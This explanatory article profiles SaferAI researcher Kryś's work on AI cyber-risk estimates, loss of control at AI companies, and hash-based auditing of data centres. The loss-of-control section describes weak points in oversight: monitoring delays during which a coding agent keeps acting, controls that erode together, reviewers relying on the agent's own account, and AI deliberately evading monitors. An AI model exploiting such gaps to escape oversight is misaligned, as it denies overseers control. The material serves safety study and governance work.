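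The models also assume that attackers have full access to an AI's dangerous abilities and that defenders don't improve. If either assumption is wrong, the harm will be lower than estimated. Murray and colleagues defend the first by arguing that determined users can still get around the safeguards of leading models, and the second by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Since the simulated experts' estimates are probably too low, it is hard to say whether the totals are too high or too low.

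Fabien's criticism is most convincing for these totals. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and suggest using the models to compare risks and set priorities. Those comparisons also need care, because narrow ranges from the simulated experts could change how the scenarios rank as well as the size of their estimated risks.

Other work on AI cyber risk also involves large uncertainty. A GovAI study, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, also converted a possible AI capability into an estimate of damage. The median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, and the researchers also warned that their sample was small and their evidence fragmentary.

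SaferAI has since begun applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and working with government AI safety institutes and the European Commission on risk modelling. Kryś said the team was supplementing the benchmarks in its cyber models with other evidence, including records of real incidents and tests in which an AI attacks a simulated computer network.

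## What else has Kryś worked on since joining SaferAI?

Besides the cyber report, Kryś has co-written a paper on how people could lose control of AI inside the companies that build it, and another on how countries could check whether a data centre keeps to an international agreement. Both date from the first half of 2026 and appeared at the Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research, held in Seoul on 10 July as part of ICML. His decentralised training paper had appeared at the first workshop a year earlier. He has also given talks and career advice through AI Safety Poland.

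### Losing control inside an AI company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) study what could go wrong when an AI company lets its own AI agents write its code. Some researchers use "loss of control" only for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others include temporary departures from intended behaviour. Carlucci and colleagues define it as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI's changes to a company's code, infrastructure, tests or deployment in time to prevent serious harm.

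Aurelio Carlucci is at the University of Oxford, and Sean Fillingham and James Walpole are independent researchers. The three share equal credit, and Kryś is listed last, with SaferAI as his affiliation. He probably supervised the project through SPAR (Supervised Program for Alignment Research), a part-time, remote programme that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors for three-month projects. He was a mentor in its spring 2026 round, from 16 February to 16 May. The acknowledgements don't describe his role, but they include thanks to SPAR's organisers. Fillingham already knew one of the project's methods from *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which he wrote with Steve Barrett and three others.

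### Why not estimate the risk step by step?

SaferAI's cyber report multiplies the probabilities of the stages of an attack. Carlucci and colleagues considered this approach for loss of control and concluded that no part of it would work.

The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue provides an agreed list of the stages of a cyberattack, but nobody has an equivalent list for the ways an AI could escape control. There has also never been a catastrophic loss of control, so there are no records from which to estimate a baseline, as there are for cybercrime. A model of this risk would need to include what an AI tends to do, not just what it can do, and tests of such tendencies are still too immature to give reliable numbers.

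The lack of past cases doesn't mean that the risk is low. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe were 45% every year. Five years would still pass without one about 5% of the time:

0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05

A short period without disasters therefore rules out very little. But a lack of past disasters can't be a decisive objection by itself, since a step-by-step model is meant to estimate rare events from more common ones. Nuclear engineers could use records of failed pumps and valves to estimate the chance of an accident that had never happened. The stronger objection is that there is no agreement on the equivalent parts for loss of control, so even experts willing to guess the probabilities would not know which ones to guess.

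Carlucci and colleagues also rejected several older methods that don't need numbers, such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to the parts that failed. These methods can miss accidents in which every part works as intended but the parts interact badly. They also tend to assume a clear triggering event, but people might lose control of AI gradually. The team chose three methods designed for such cases and applied each to an imaginary AI company whose coding agent works under monitoring, code review and other safeguards.

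### Who is responsible for what?

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) examines the plan for a system to identify who is supposed to make each decision, what information they receive and how they coordinate.

AI companies don't publish such a plan, so the team assembled one from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company reports, and Californian and EU law. Where these sources left something out, the team recorded a gap. It then checked each of the plan's requirements against outside research, whistleblowers' accounts and investigative reporting, and marked it as supported, violated or unknown.

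The public documents describe technical safeguards in some detail, including restricted access, monitoring and code review. They contain much less about who is in charge. Carlucci and colleagues found no named person or team responsible for:

- setting the policy on who and what gets access
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing or restricting a model
- reporting incidents

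California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, already requires the risk assessments and summaries, so outsiders should be able to verify who does them. The documents also name someone who can allow a model to be used inside the company before a full audit, but nobody who can restrict its use again. They describe tools that enforce rules, such as lists of commands an agent may run, but don't name anyone who keeps the rules up to date.

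Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company might have someone in each of these roles without disclosing it, so the finding covers only what the public can check. The plan combines several companies' documents, so one company's detail can fill another's gap, and any single company's documents could be less complete than the plan.

### Late orders and gradual drift

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts by mapping who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. It then looks for orders that would be dangerous if given at the wrong time, stopped too soon or never given. In the team's model, a safety team oversees the engineers and the AI agent, the engineers direct the agent, and both the engineers and the agent change the company's code.

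One danger is that the order to shut down the agent comes too late, which can happen even if nothing breaks. The warning might wait in a queue, or the safety team might recognise the problem but need approval to act. OpenAI has reported a 30-minute delay in reviewing the activity of its internal coding agents. An agent taking one action every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how small, normal variations in people's work can combine into a serious problem. Carlucci and colleagues describe four ways this could happen at an AI company:

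- **Controls weaken together.** Staff grant exceptions, switch off alerts that never find anything and review more code in the same time. Each change is reasonable, but all of them reduce safety.
- **A new model arrives overnight.** The monitoring still fits the old model's abilities.
- **The AI's work becomes the standard.** Over months, the agent writes more of the code and tests against which people judge its later work, so its mistakes begin to look normal.
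- **The explanation comes with the code.** Reviewers read the agent's account of what it did and check whether the code matches, instead of judging the code independently.

An invented example shows why it matters that controls weaken together. Suppose three independent checks each catch 90% of dangerous changes. Then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, get past all three. If every check drops to 70%, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, get through, 27 times as many. A company that looked at each check separately would see a moderate decline and could easily miss how much protection it had lost.

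FRAM is meant for observing real work, but the team had only documents, so their analysis can't show whether any of these patterns occurs at a real company. FRAM also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best. This part of the analysis therefore leaves out an AI that deliberately tries to evade its monitors, which is one of the most discussed routes to losing control. The team also used language models to suggest patterns and scenarios, which may have influenced what they considered. They point out that other analysts could reasonably have found different hazards, and they don't rank theirs by likelihood or severity because the necessary data aren't public.

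These limits make the results more useful as a list of things to investigate than as an assessment of how safe AI companies are. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies run the same analyses with internal data. They also want regulators to ask for regular figures on how well controls work, such as the time from an alert to an intervention, or the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. A published policy can't show whether those figures are getting worse. Some of these figures could help an attacker, so the public would see only summaries, and a designated auditor would get the full data in confidence.

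### Checking a data centre without trusting it

The other paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, is about how countries could detect cheating if they agreed to limit AI development. A government might not want foreign inspectors to read everything its data centres process, but the inspectors would have no reason to trust records that the data centre's owner could edit. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check the records later without giving the inspectors a copy.

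Naci Cankaya writes in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that the work began at a research competition run by Apart Research. This was apparently the event that Apart Research announced in *The Technical AI Governance Hackathon* for 30 January to 1 February 2026, with SaferAI's Henry Papadatos among the speakers. Cankaya and Kryś worked with Jonathan Ng, Luke Marks and Felix Krückel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published the paper on 28 April.

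It was a workshop paper and not part of ICML's main proceedings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has proposed an international agreement to restrict AI training, lists it in its *Summary* (2026) among six workshop papers from its Technical Governance Team. Cankaya wrote another of the six.

The proposal relies on hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from data. The same data always give the same hash, and even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data, but someone can guess the data and check whether the hash matches.

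A device on every cable in or out of the data centre would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the auditor, while the operator kept the full records. The auditor could later demand the data behind any hash. The operator would send those data to a secure facility, which would check that they give the same hash and rerun the AI to see whether the stated inputs produce the stated outputs. An operator who had changed the records afterwards could not produce data that matched the hash.

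In the paper's example, each hash covers 150 packets of data, and each packet carries one token, which is a word or part of a word. The first prompt produces an answer of 120 tokens and the second an answer of 70. The first hash therefore covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the remaining 40 go into the next hash. If the auditor picks the first hash, the operator has to supply both prompts. Larger groups of packets would mean fewer hashes to store but more work to rerun for each check.

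### How many checks are enough?

The auditor doesn't have to check everything. Suppose that the operator has misreported 0.1% of the records. A single random check then has a 99.9% chance of missing the false ones, but the chance that 3,200 checks all miss them is small:

0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04

The auditor would therefore have about a 96% chance of catching the operator. This figure depends on the share of false records and hardly at all on their total number, so a huge data centre needs about as many checks as a small one. Smaller violations are much harder to find. If only 0.01% of the records were false, the same 3,200 checks would find one about 27% of the time, and the auditor would need about 32,000 checks to reach 96% again.

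Storage also seems affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 advanced AI chips would have to keep up to 1,260 petabytes of records a year. At early 2026 prices, the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. The estimate assumes very wasteful storage, so the real cost could be much lower.

The auditor might also try to learn secrets by guessing. If each hash covered only one token and nothing unpredictable, such as the time, the auditor could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens a model might produce and see which one matched. With seven tokens and about 1,000 plausible choices for each, there are 10²¹ combinations, which one very fast specialised chip could try in roughly two months. Cankaya and colleagues suggest hashing at least ten tokens together, which would make guessing impractical.

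Neither side would need to trust the other's electronics. The design uses glass splitters that copy the light in a fibre-optic cable without chips or software, so both sides can watch the same signals. Where the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a secret number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side can choose the result.

### What the design leaves unsolved

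Its main weakness is that rerunning an AI doesn't always give exactly the same answer, partly because computers round numbers. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 back to 100, and adding another 0.4 would change nothing. If it added the two 0.4s first, it would get 0.8, and adding 100 would then give 101 after rounding. AI chips do a vast number of these additions, and their order can vary. If an auditor has to accept an approximate match, a dishonest operator has some room to alter the outputs.

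Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, published on 5 June 2026, showed that software can predict and reproduce these rounding decisions. According to MIRI, the auditor doesn't need the same hardware as long as the details of the operator's setup are known. The paper, which Kryś did not co-author, won a best paper award at the workshop.

The team has simulated the components in software but has not built the device, and it wants security specialists to try to break the design. Someone would also have to make sure that no information leaves the data centre by another route. Even then, the device is meant to stop an operator from getting the results of secret work out, and would not prevent the work itself. Checking whether the declared work is legal would be a separate task.

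The device also can't help with computers that inspectors don't know about, which connects it to Kryś's earlier research on decentralised training. In another paper in MIRI's summary, Robi Rahman estimates that a developer could exceed the highest existing regulatory threshold for training compute with less than $4 billion of hardware, split between sites too small to trigger monitoring. The cost would be unappealing but not prohibitive. Rahman suggests tracking chips, limiting unregistered hardware and supporting whistleblowers.

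### AI Safety Poland

Kryś was an early member of AI Safety Poland, a group of unpaid volunteers that Marcel Windys and Jakub Nowak started as an online workspace (AI Safety Poland, 2026). He was based in London and began offering career advice to Polish people who wanted to work in AI safety. The group's update on its activities lists him among the five people behind its first projects, which included a website and a series of online talks.

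AI Safety Poland considers career advice its most effective activity. Its *Career Mentoring* page describes a 30-minute video call about a person's next steps, skills and useful contacts, with an optional follow-up after 6 to 12 months. The page doesn't name the advisers.

Kryś's introductory talk of 23 October 2025 opened the online series. The abstract from AI Safety Poland lists deepfakes, mass unemployment and superintelligent AI among the risks. Kryś was also due to explain the main kinds of work in the field, from technical research to international governance, and how newcomers could get involved. The event page lists 43 attendees.

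On 24 March 2026, he spoke about compute governance at a meeting in Wrocław that the group organised with the Wrocław AI Team. About 160 people came, mostly IT workers, students and researchers, which made it the group's largest success up to then. According to the update, Kryś's talk was the more technical of the two that evening and interested even organisers who knew the subject. The update doesn't describe his arguments.

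The group also planned a larger event, Warsaw AI Safety Day, for 24 October 2026. AI Safety Poland's *Save the Date!* (2026) gave an expected attendance of almost 250 and named a student group and the machine learning organisation ML in PL as partners, but it listed no speakers and didn't mention Kryś. A web search found no programme or report of the event, so it is unclear whether he took part. A search for papers under his name found none later than June 2026.
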